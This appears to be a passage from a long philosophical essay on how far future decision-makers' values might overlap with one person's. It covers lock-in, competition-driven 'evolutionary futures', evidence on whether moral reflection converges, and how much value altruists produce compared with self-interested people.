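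Patient families could come to own a much larger share of wealth. Suppose most families spend everything their wealth earns, so it never grows, while a few families who together own 1% of all wealth live on their wages and reinvest their whole return, doubling their wealth each generation. If returns don't fall as savings accumulate, these few families will own half of all wealth in under seven generations, or about two hundred years.

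People have been able to save and invest for much longer than that, and no such dynasty owns half the world. Taxes, wars and bad investments are part of the reason, and returns would probably fall as savings grew. Inheritance may matter just as much. If half of the patient families' wealth in each generation passes to heirs who spend like everyone else, the loss cancels the doubling, and the wealth in patient hands never rises above 1% of the total. This supports Christiano's view that selection for patience has been weak because people can't pass their values on. It also suggests that selection could become strong quite suddenly if they could.

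Ana should also ask what the money is for. A fortune that grows for two centuries to keep one family rich is patient capital, but it does nothing for happy strangers or for animals. To estimate how saving affects her overlap, she would need to know how much long-term wealth belongs to people or foundations with aims like hers, and how often those aims survive a change of trustees.

### Lock-in before patience has worked

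All these estimates assume that competition continues long enough. One person or group might gain lasting control first, and the future would then reflect whatever values were powerful at that moment.

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes how economic growth could concentrate power. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that already has 15%, roughly the position of China or the United States, to something like 95%. This seems too high. If the country's output grew relative to everyone else's by the same factor as Britain's did, about 17, its share would reach about three quarters. That might still be enough for world conquest, but weapons can help poorer countries offset a large difference in wealth. North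 Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. Several countries might also accelerate at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

Someone who gained control of the world would still have to keep their values in place. Assadi thinks AI that can do almost all human work could make this possible. Such systems need not age or die, they could store complex values with digital error correction, and their operators could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Technology that extended human life indefinitely could have a similar effect, because leaders could stay in office and no new generation would replace them.

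This is a problem for Christiano's argument. Selection for patience becomes strong only when people can pass their values on accurately, but the same ability makes lock-in possible. When the technology to do this arrives, patient people may have had no time to gain influence relative to others. In Crawford's model with the hostile group, a lock-in at step five would leave 81% of influence with people who care mainly about the short term, even though both patient groups were growing much faster.

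A group with an advantage of 0.1 per generation needs 46 generations to grow from 1% to half the population. If the chance of lock-in is 1% per generation, there is a 63% chance that it won't have happened by then. If the chance is 5% per generation, this falls to about 9%. Faster selection would improve these odds, and digital minds that can copy themselves might compress many generations into a few years. But whoever owns the computers would decide which minds get copied, so the patient would gain only if they owned enough computers.

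Crawford considers whether Ana's allies could lock in their own values before a hostile group outnumbers them. He doubts that they would be first, since they are cautious about drastic action, especially lock-in. They might also discover later that they had locked in the wrong values. People who are certain of their views have neither reason to wait, so an early lock-in would probably favour them over thoughtful people, even if thoughtful people outnumbered them.

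### Futures that nobody chooses

It is also possible that nobody's values will carry much weight. In what Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*, competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given a choice.

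Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. Competition could settle into a stable state where certain practices remain advantageous forever, or it could change what people want, so that they would choose differently even if they later gained control of events. For instance, employers might copy and modify digital minds to make them better workers, perhaps by giving them more joy in their work or more fear of failure. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete. Or settlers in space might spend all their resources on further expansion, because those who spent any on other things fell behind.

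Christiano would answer that far-sighted altruists can expand just as fast and spend their resources on happiness afterwards. This works only if the race to expand eventually ends, because until then altruists who keep up with it can't spend anything on what they value. If it never ends, Ana could agree completely with everyone in power and still get almost nothing she wants. Her value overlap measures only what she loses through differences in values, so she has to estimate the loss from competition separately.

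Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and enforced the rules without outside help. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

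If competition would determine the future whenever all three are absent, then the probability of an evolutionary future is at least:

*P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)*

If each of these is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%, which Assadi would reduce to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. He argues that dismissing the possibility requires a specific set of very confident beliefs. Someone who was nearly 80% confident of each safeguard would get a minimum of about 1%. Being 80% confident may not sound extreme, but she would have to be that confident of each safeguard even after learning that the earlier ones had failed. A world that couldn't form a government would probably also find it hard to enforce agreements between rival powers, so that much confidence in the second safeguard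 is difficult to justify.

The assumption behind the formula is also questionable, because none of the three safeguards exists today, yet people still make many choices that should make them less competitive. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and Assadi thinks relaxing the rules could make these countries more competitive. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. People can survive uncompetitive choices while they are far richer than they need to be to stay alive, and technology changes too quickly for any way of life to drive out the others. If growth stops because resources run out, population could catch up with wealth, and there would be enough time for selection to eliminate less competitive ways of life.

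The safeguards also have drawbacks. A world government could stop harmful competition, but it could also become a tyranny, with no rivals to compare it with or escape to. Ana's overlap would then depend on the values of a few people. A world government might also fail to last. Assadi notes that one that ruled for a million years before breaking up would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

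A defensive advantage would not require anyone to rule the world. The expansion of the universe might eventually provide one, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. People could then safely use their resources for something other than competition, if they had kept up until that point and still wanted the same things. Assadi is unsure whether anyone would give up present consumption for a benefit so far away, but if Christiano is right about selection, the people still competing by then will be the ones most willing to wait.

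## Testing whether reflection brings values together

Whoever controls the far future may have a very long time to reflect before deciding how to use it. How much their values overlap with Ana's therefore depends on where reflection leads people. If it leads most people to the view she would reach, drift and selection matter much less, because people who start with very different values could still end up wanting what she would want on reflection. If it leads people to different views, even a future run by people like her neighbours could contain little of what she would want.

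### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose researchers could score how much weight people give to animals, from 0 to 100, before and after a long period of reflection. We can describe the possible results with one equation:

*final view = common pull + b × starting view + chance influences*

Here *b* is the share of an initial difference that survives reflection. If reflection brings most people to one view, *b* is close to 0 and chance matters little. If people's starting points determine their final views, *b* is close to 1, or higher if reflection exaggerates the differences. If reflection scatters people, their final views depend mostly on chance influences, such as which book they happened to read first. For these three hypotheses, in that order, the table sets *b* to 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and the standard deviation of chance influences to 5, 5 and 30 points.

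| Hypothesis | Final gap between the averages of two groups that began 40 points apart | Typical gap between two separate reflections by the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 4 | 7 |
| Dependence on starting point | 40 | 7 |
| Scattering | 4 | 42 |

A good test has to compare both group averages and each person's separate reflections. Random changes cancel out in an average, so a researcher who looked only at group averages could mistake scattering for convergence. Comparing only a person's separate reflections would not distinguish convergence from dependence on the starting point. Whether reflection brings values together may also differ from one moral question to another.

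Forethought warns against reading too much into present agreement, because people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart.

Even real convergence would not be enough for Ana if its cause had nothing to do with good reasons. For example, a government that controlled every school could bring everyone to the same view. Ana would need to know that she would also reach that view through a way of thinking she endorses.

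### Why people who think longer might agree

Many moral disputes, including some about euthanasia, are really about facts, and better evidence could end them. Others come from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. Forethought accepts that advanced AI could clear up many disputes of both kinds. AI could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. The essay quotes Nick Bostrom's speculation that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are unsuited to it, which would make our most celebrated philosophers "like dogs walking on their hind legs".

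However, people can't always tell from an error what they should believe instead. Suppose a man thinks that hurting a dog for a trivial benefit is wrong, that hurting a pig for the same benefit is fine, and that the two animals don't differ in any important way. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. He might stop buying bacon, or he might decide that dogs matter less than he thought. Two people who begin with the same inconsistent beliefs could therefore disagree more after correcting them.

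Another argument for convergence is based on what Forethought calls *meta-ethical hedonism*, the view that goodness is a property of conscious experiences and that someone who has a good experience becomes more likely to believe that it is good. People could then agree that bliss is good without sharing any moral assumptions, because each of them could feel that it is. This is probably the most promising route to wide convergence, because it could work even for aliens.

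Forethought sees some merit in the view but thinks nobody should be confident of it. People would have to try the relevant experiences, and the best ones may be so alien that no one could have them and remain human. It is also hard to tell whether an experience has revealed something about value. In his essay on the limits of idealised values, Carlsmith imagines machines that produce such intense bliss that regular users come to consider time inside them the highest good. The users may have discovered how good bliss is, or the machines may have given them something like an addiction, and they would say the same thing in either case.

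### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or thinks. Forethought considers convergence more likely if they are right, because there would be moral truths for everyone to discover. But those truths could be very different from what people want. The correct view might seem weird to most people, and even those who learned what it requires might not want to do it.

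How serious this problem is depends partly on how moral belief relates to motivation. *Internalists* think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat averse to doing it. If so, people who suspect that the moral truth would demand sacrifices have a reason not to learn it. Forethought compares this to many people's reluctance to hear a lecture about their duty to give to charity. *Externalists* think that someone can hold a moral belief and feel no motivation to act on it. In that case, everyone could agree about what is best and carry on as before, much as some people accept that they ought to donate but never do.

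Many people may not want open-ended reflection. Politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Similarly, future people could tell an AI adviser to take environmentalism or their religion for granted and reason from there. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject reflecting on what is good as such, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their more reflective self unpleasantly alien. That self could try to explain its reasons, but it might persuade them no better than we could persuade a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

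The comparison with the priest is a little unfair, because he would have to take in four thousand years of change in one conversation. His descendants came to value privacy gradually. People could approach a strange moral truth the same way if each step looked reasonable to those who took it. The worry about motivation is harder to answer. If 90% of those in power learned the truth but 30% of them acted on it, a survey of beliefs would show near-unanimity, while only 27% of those in power would be working towards the best future.

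### If there are none

If no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, the gap between what morality requires and what people want is much smaller. On the simplest version of this view, *subjectivism*, one outcome is morally better than another for you if you prefer it. But people's present preferences conflict, so future society can't match them all.

A more careful subjectivist would appeal instead to the preferences people would have after reflection. These could converge if one process of reflection were correct for everyone. Forethought replies that someone who doubts objective moral truths should also doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. If each person follows the process they favour, they will differ in how much they trust their first intuitions, how much they value simple theories, whether they insist on consistency, and how far they are willing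 to move from their starting views.

They would also face many moral questions that correct facts and good logic leave open. Forethought's main example is two people who have both come to accept classical utilitarianism, the form of total utilitarianism that counts only happiness and suffering. Today they would agree about almost every policy. But suppose each controls a galaxy and has the technology to create any kind of mind. They have to decide what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. One might fill her galaxy with vast, slow minds in serene contemplation, and the other his with tiny, fast minds in brief ecstasy. Engineers could tell them how to make more of either, but if no facts about the experiences themselves show which is better, the two need not agree, and each may think the other has wasted a galaxy.

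Forethought thinks shared human nature is far too weak to guide people to the same answer, and compares expecting this to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Most possible experiences are ones no human has had, so evolution has given people no common reaction to them. People may also change themselves in different ways, some staying roughly human and others becoming digital minds of many kinds, and they may rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

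The example shows that the two utilitarians could easily choose differently, but not how much they would lose as a result. Suppose there are five open questions, each with ten equally tempting answers. If the two answer independently, the chance that they agree on all five is one in 100,000. Suppose they disagree on all five and the losses multiply. If each different answer loses 10% of what is at stake, each utilitarian still gets 59% of what they wanted from the other's galaxy. If each loses 90%, they get 0.001%. Forethought relies on its earlier argument that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, so the example should worry someone much less if they hold an easygoing moral view, on which many futures are close to the best.

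Carlsmith adds that one person's reflection may have no single end point. What people come to value often depends on the order of events, such as whom they meet and what they read first, and this may still be true of someone who eventually learns everything. He imagines an altruist who finds out that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no false claims or bad logic. She could regard the novel as brainwashing and avoid it, or read it and conclude that it had shown her a better way to live. She cannot settle the matter by asking which version of herself approves of the process, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of having been brainwashed.

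He thinks that even if his possible future selves disagreed about what is best, hardly any of them would want to devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. Reflection might therefore still be useful for ruling out many terrible futures, even if it doesn't identify a best one. For Ana, this could mean that future people reliably stop torturing animals but never agree with her about what to do with the galaxies.

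These arguments undermine the common idea that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. If there are moral truths compelling enough to make humans converge, they should make other reasoning beings converge too. If there are none, Forethought thinks the preferences humans share are too vague to make them converge. It therefore considers it more likely that almost nobody converges, or that a fairly large share of all reasoning beings do, than that only humans do.

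### Smith's case for convergence and Sobel's reply

The philosopher Michael Smith gave one of the best-known arguments for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He claimed that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. He defined a fully rational agent as one who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, reasons correctly, does not suffer from conditions like depression, and tries to make her desires coherent and justified. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, that it has ended deadlocks in the past, and that some remaining disagreements clearly come from poor reasoning.

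Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objects that people have often reached agreement for reasons other than facts and logic. The arguments that won may have contained errors, relied on religious authority, or been directed at people who were in no position to object. Many were also between people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education, and who may only have been discovering that they agreed all along. Supporting Smith's claim would require a series of historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

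Sobel also points out that agreement means little if we describe it vaguely enough. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but we can't infer from that what they would do with a galaxy. At the other extreme, nobody expects them all to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith can accept that tastes differ, because a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel replies by distinguishing tastes from *ideals*, which are preferences that a person wants to follow even in circumstances where they no longer have them. Someone who hates cruelty does not want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Smith's full convergence would require rational agents to agree on which of their preferences are ideals, and on the ideals themselves.

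The distinction between tastes and ideals is also useful to Ana, because her overlap falls mainly when ideals differ. A survey that measured the two together would make people seem further apart than they are on what matters to her.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that the argument for convergence he made in a book thirty years earlier fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases ethics on principles that people could agree to. To say which of them has reasoned badly, we would need to know which starting premises deserve belief. Smith can't settle that by appealing to the moral truth, because his theory relies on the convergence of ideal reasoners to establish what the moral truth is.

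Smith now offers a different argument, which starts from the idea that an agent is a being that forms beliefs and acts to satisfy its desires. Agents can be better or worse at this, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off a host. An ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, even when circumstances change, but its own later desires or other agents might get in the way. Smith argues that ideal agents would be most reliable if they all had two strong desires: that everyone has the ability to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and that they themselves don't interfere when others use that ability. He concludes that an agent without those desires is open to rational criticism.

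Even if this argument works, it would give Ana only part of what she wants. Smith counts kangaroos, magpies and sharks as agents, so a desire to help all agents might protect her animals. But that desire does not obviously settle how many new beings to create, or whether blissful beings with few desires are better than ambitious ones. A selfish person could also accept that he is a poor example of an agent and not mind. Smith's ideal agents would agree, but real people might never become ideal or want to.

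### What short experiments show

No experiment has lasted long enough to test these arguments directly. The closest are deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of people before and after a period of deliberation. Participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, and question experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, while a control group answered the same survey questions without taking part. Among the participants, supporters of the two parties moved much closer on policy and disliked each other less afterward.

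*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) found a more modest effect overall. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls, discussion made opinions within the groups only slightly more alike. Both results can be true, because two parties' averages can move closer while people within each small group still disagree. Since the polls concern policy and the briefings supply facts, they are better evidence of how far information reduces disagreement than of whether people with different ultimate values would come to share the same ones.

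AI can now run part of such a discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked these, criticised the favourite, and ranked the revised versions. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

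*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a later review, more than 56% preferred the AI's version. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after people just shared their opinions with each other.

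*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later discussion of the experiment by some of the same researchers, adds that they repeated it with a representative sample of the UK population and found separate groups shifting in the same direction on certain topics. This is the most interesting result for Ana, because if each group had only compromised among its own members, different groups should have settled in different places. The common shift suggests a shared cause. Good arguments could explain it, but so could the AI, because the same system wrote every group's statements.

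The Habermas Machine selects statements it predicts people will endorse, which also limits what the result can show. Two people can endorse the same carefully worded statement about the voting age and still want different things. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. After processing participants' criticisms, the machine also tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight, so what a group agrees on depends partly on how the machine mediates. The 2026 review reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas had in mind.

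*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. To overcome this limit on human attention, the paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This could allow far longer discussions, but if two representatives agreed, we would still have to find out whether the people they represent would accept the result.

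An experiment with university students also measured what people did, which none of these had done. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also collected campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

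A short class can change both opinions and behaviour, which counts against the fear that moral arguments never motivate anyone. But this isn't evidence of convergence. When 29% of students hold a view, two students picked at random disagree about it 41% of the time, and when 43% hold it, they disagree 49% of the time. The class moved average opinion towards one side and, for the moment, increased disagreement. The students had also read a case against eating meat, and a different article might have moved them the other way.

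Professional philosophers have reflected for much longer, but their judgments still depend on irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked philosophers and other academics about runaway-trolley cases, in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. They varied the order of the cases, and the order affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue. It also did not shrink when the researchers made people wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case.

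This supports the scattering hypothesis, because a person's view on a hard case can depend on which case they saw first. But the effect might fade in someone who reconsidered the cases many times, and it may be small compared with the differences between people's settled views. The experiment also used puzzles that experts find difficult, where we would expect small influences to matter most.

Surveys of philosophers show how much disagreement remains after years of study. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers at leading departments. About 26% accepted or leaned towards deontology (which bases ethics on duties and rights), 24% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18% towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character). The rest gave other answers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget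 and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 survey, which had 1,785 respondents and allowed them to choose more than one theory. About 32% supported deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics.

The two surveys cover different sets of philosophers and count answers differently, so the percentages do not measure a trend. But they show that eleven more years of argument had not settled the debate. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths to converge on, with 56% favouring moral realism in the first survey and 62% in the second. They agree more on some other questions. In 2020, 77% said they would not enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they wanted, and 13% said they would.

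Respondents came largely from English-speaking universities and had read many of the same books, so a sample of the world's population might disagree more. But philosophers specialise in unresolved questions and earn credit for finding objections, which may prolong disputes. The surveys can't separate these influences because they don't record what each person believed before studying philosophy.

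### A better test

A proper test would begin with people who differ far more than the members of any of these groups. Researchers could recruit 200 people from each of six communities with different religions, levels of wealth and moral traditions, perhaps including Pentecostals in Nairobi, Hindu farmers in Gujarat and secular graduates in Stockholm. Before the study began, participants would answer the questionnaire about the year 3000 twice, a few weeks apart, to show how much their answers change without any intervention.

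That baseline matters because random error can look like convergence. If some people give extreme answers by mistake, their later answers will tend to be more moderate even if they never think about the subject again. If the two initial answers have a correlation of 0.7 and the same spread, researchers would estimate *b* at about 0.7 even though nobody had changed their mind. A control group that fills in every questionnaire but does no guided reflection would show how much of the apparent change comes from error.

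The other participants would be paid to spend two years on the questions. Some would receive only factual information, and the rest would also study moral arguments from several traditions. Comparing the two groups would show how much agreement comes from facts alone. Participants should work separately until after the final measurement, since in discussion they may agree out of politeness or deference. They should also have different tutors, because if everyone consulted the same AI system, its opinions could make their views converge even if the arguments did not.

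Researchers could pair people from the same community who gave nearly identical answers, since the same person can't reflect twice from the start, and give each member of a pair the same material in a different random order. If the members of pairs end up far apart compared with similar pairs in the control group, chance and reading order matter a lot. If they stay close while communities stay apart, starting points matter most. Convergence would require the gaps within pairs and between communities to shrink, along with the total spread of answers. Tutors should also ask participants why they made each change, since Sobel's standard requires people to agree because of facts and logic.

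Before the study, participants would say whether they want to follow whatever views they reach after reflection. At the end, they would receive a month's income, which they could keep or divide among causes that fit different answers, such as protecting animals, helping strangers or supporting their own community. The researchers would repeat the offer a year later. Someone who now says that animals matter greatly but gives nothing to protect them on either occasion has changed her opinion but not her behavior. If most participants did this, the result would support Forethought's worry about motivation, even if their opinions had converged.

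Two years is still very short compared with the thousands or millions of years future people might have. People might agree early on because they have made the easy corrections but not yet reached the hard questions, or disagree because they have not yet considered all the arguments. The researchers could look for signs of this by measuring views every few months. If the gaps between communities shrank quickly and then levelled off well above zero, most of the agreement would probably have come from correcting factual mistakes and obvious errors. If the gaps were still shrinking at the end, especially on questions about which experiences are best, Ana would have a much stronger reason to expect convergence than anyone has now.

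## Comparing what altruism and self-interest would produce

Suppose that, after reflection, a few future decision-makers want to make the world good by standards close to Ana's, and the rest mainly want good lives for themselves. How good the future is by Ana's standards then depends on how much value each group produces with the resources it controls. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano suspected that altruists would produce most of the value even with only 1% of the resources. He described his answer as mostly vague hand-waving, but a short formula shows when he would be right.

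### What one percent can do

Let *a* be the share of resources that people use altruistically. Let *k* be the value that a unit of those resources produces, divided by the value of a unit that people use for themselves. If value adds up across resources, then:

*altruists' share of all value = ak ÷ (ak + 1 − a)*

For example, suppose altruists own 100 of 10,000 planets and self-interested people own the rest. If Ana values each altruist-owned planet at 100 and each of the others at 1, the altruists produce 10,000 of the 19,900 in total value, or about half. The table shows other values of *k* when *a* is 1%. The last column gives Ana's overlap before any bargaining, if the altruists share her values exactly.

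| *k* | Altruists' share of all value | Ana's value overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.011 |

The altruists do equally well by Ana's standard in every row, so their share rises only because everything else is worth less to her. If Christiano is right about the 1%, Ana should hope that altruists end up with much more than that, as he expects them to.

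The value of *k* also affects what she should do now. If the altruists' resources doubled to 2%, the total value would rise by about 8% when *k* is 10, and by about 91% when *k* is 1,000. If people instead became 10% better at creating value while pursuing good lives for themselves, the total would rise by about 9% when *k* is 10, and by less than 1% when *k* is 1,000.

Because *a* measures resources rather than people, it would still be 1% if everyone spent 1% of their wealth altruistically. But Ana should count only altruism whose aims she shares. If four fifths of altruistic spending goes to saving souls, which she values no more than selfish spending, *a* falls to 0.2%. With a *k* of 100, the altruistic spending she counts would then produce about 17% of the value instead of half.

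### Why Christiano expects a large difference

Christiano first argues that *k* should be at least 1. If self-interested people were creating more value than altruists by the altruists' own standard, altruists could copy them. But this argument holds only if altruists can recognise their mistakes. If they filled their planets with digital minds that they wrongly believed to be happy, *k* could be zero.

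He then gives two reasons to think *k* is much larger than 1. The first is that people who want good lives for themselves have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to use resources efficiently for later generations. Suppose a planet could support ten billion happy people, but its owner only wants company, staff and an audience. If 100 million people are enough for that, *k* is 100, even if they are all as happy as the people altruists would have created.

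The second reason is that self-interest might not make the new beings happy. Christiano imagines a future where almost all resources support machinery that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Such minds would not make themselves happier out of self-interest, because they would keep pursuing what they already wanted. He thinks people could avoid this future only by coordinating, unless some law of nature made productive beings happy, which he finds implausible.

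Factory farming supports the second reason better than the first. People pursuing their own interests already breed tens of billions of animals a year, so self-interest does not always leave the world empty. But farmers raise these animals for food and have little reason to make them happy unless it affects profits. If future businesses find digital workers equally useful, self-interest could create an enormous population whose lives go badly.

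In *Can goodness compete?*, his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith considers how much of what people value might survive intense competition even if nobody aims at it. Any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world may be conscious, in which case the future would contain a lot of consciousness. He thinks pleasure is less likely to come automatically. Consciousness without pleasure would leave Ana with something close to Christiano's joyless minds.

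### If extra lives add nothing

Christiano assumes that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who judges a world by its people's average quality of life would not think the planet with 100 million inhabitants was worse for having fewer people, so his first reason would not persuade them. They would still care about the second, because they want whoever exists to be happy.

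Other views about population can make *k* larger. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. Suppose that level is 5, self-interested people create lives with a wellbeing of 6, and altruists use the same resources to create the same number of lives at 10. If we add up wellbeing, *k* is about 1.7, but on the critical-level view it is 5. If the self-interested people instead created lives at 4, each of those lives would make the world worse on this view, even though the people living them were glad to be alive.

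When selfish uses of resources are bad overall, the formula no longer gives a meaningful share. If altruists hold 1% of resources, the other 99% can cancel all the good they do even if each unit does only about a hundredth as much harm as an altruistic unit does good. Ana has to consider this possibility because she cares about animals, and a few cruel industries could outweigh everything her allies achieve.

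The formula also fails for someone who thinks value has a low upper limit. If self-interested people could create a common-sense utopia on their own, the future would already be close to that limit, and altruists could add very little however many planets they had. Christiano's 1% claim is therefore most plausible for people who think value grows with the number of happy lives. He says he knows several people who think productive people are morally valuable, and accepts that his analysis may not apply to them.

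### Evidence about *k*

One way to estimate *k* is to ask how much better the best uses of resources are than typical ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines "extremity of the best", roughly the hypothesis that the best uses create more than a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as other good uses that are likely in the future. If this is true, and altruists find the best uses while everyone else chooses ordinary ones, *k* exceeds 1,000.

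Reports of extreme experiences provide some evidence. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too, in which case each doubling of the stimulus would add only a fixed amount of pleasure.

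People's choices also count against the hypothesis. Forethought asks readers to compare ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of their lives with three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. But they may just be unable to imagine how good the best possible experience would be.

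All of this evidence comes from human brains, which did not evolve for happiness. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future within minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time. This could explain why it is so much easier to cause humans terrible pain than extreme joy. Beings with a different origin might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. Forethought concludes that we should be agnostic about the hypothesis. In their earlier essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought it likely that a few uses of resources would be far better than the rest, partly because wealth, city sizes and the results of health programmes follow this pattern.

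Results from present charities don't transfer easily to the far future. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much for someone with a hundredth of the donor's income. That would make *k* about 100 for a gift to such a person, but the advantage would disappear if everyone were rich. Ana could learn more from beings that people create for their own purposes, such as livestock. If breeders could make animals much happier at almost no cost and still chose not to, that would suggest a high *k*.

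Even averaging over different values of *k* is difficult. Suppose Ana thinks 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally likely, and altruists hold 1% of resources. If she holds the value of an altruistic planet fixed across the three cases, altruists produce about 21% of the expected value. If she instead holds the value of a self-interested planet fixed, they produce about 79%. The first approach makes sense if she is mainly unsure how good self-interested planets will be, and the second if she is mainly unsure how much better altruists could do.

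### The best case for self-interest

Economic growth is the most encouraging precedent for the idea that self-interest could produce a good future. As Forethought points out, very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, yet humanity is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago. Adam Smith explained that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner because it is in their own interest. People who trade and work together can all gain, and if they also learned what was truly good for them, they might improve their lives enough to make the future close to the best possible.

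Meta-ethical hedonism supports a second argument for self-interest, as well as the earlier one for moral convergence. If people can tell an experience is good by having it, those who wanted only good experiences for themselves would tend to discover the same ones. If the value of the world is also the total wellbeing in it, the world they made might be much like one altruists had designed. Forethought adds that something similar could happen if wellbeing consists of getting what you want. In either case, *k* would be close to 1.

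However, if people could not have the best experiences while remaining human, self-interest would give them no reason to create beings who could have those experiences. Forethought suggests that people might stop caring about personal identity after reflection. But then they would no longer be self-interested in the usual sense, and the creation of those beings could be attributed to altruism instead.

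People may also reject what is best for them. Even if only pleasure matters to their wellbeing, they might not want to become machines for producing it. Self-interested people can neglect valuable things that benefit no one in particular, such as untouched wilderness on a planet that nobody visits. On some egalitarian views, pursuing self-interest can even make the world worse, because gains for people who are already well off increase inequality.

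The comparison with growth has weaknesses. People can easily see why money is useful, but what is ultimately good for them may be much less obvious. Forethought also doubts that self-interest produces as much wealth in the long run as selfless devotion to the world's total wealth would. Growth is good evidence that self-interested people can make the future far better than the present, but much weaker evidence that Ana's overlap will be high.

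Self-interested people would still create some of what she values as a by-product. Whatever they want, they will probably need knowledge and feats of engineering to get it, and these may be valuable in themselves. But people who want something only because it is useful will usually produce far less of it than people who want as much of it as possible. These by-products could keep *k* from becoming enormous without bringing it down to 1.

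### Whether wealth makes people more altruistic

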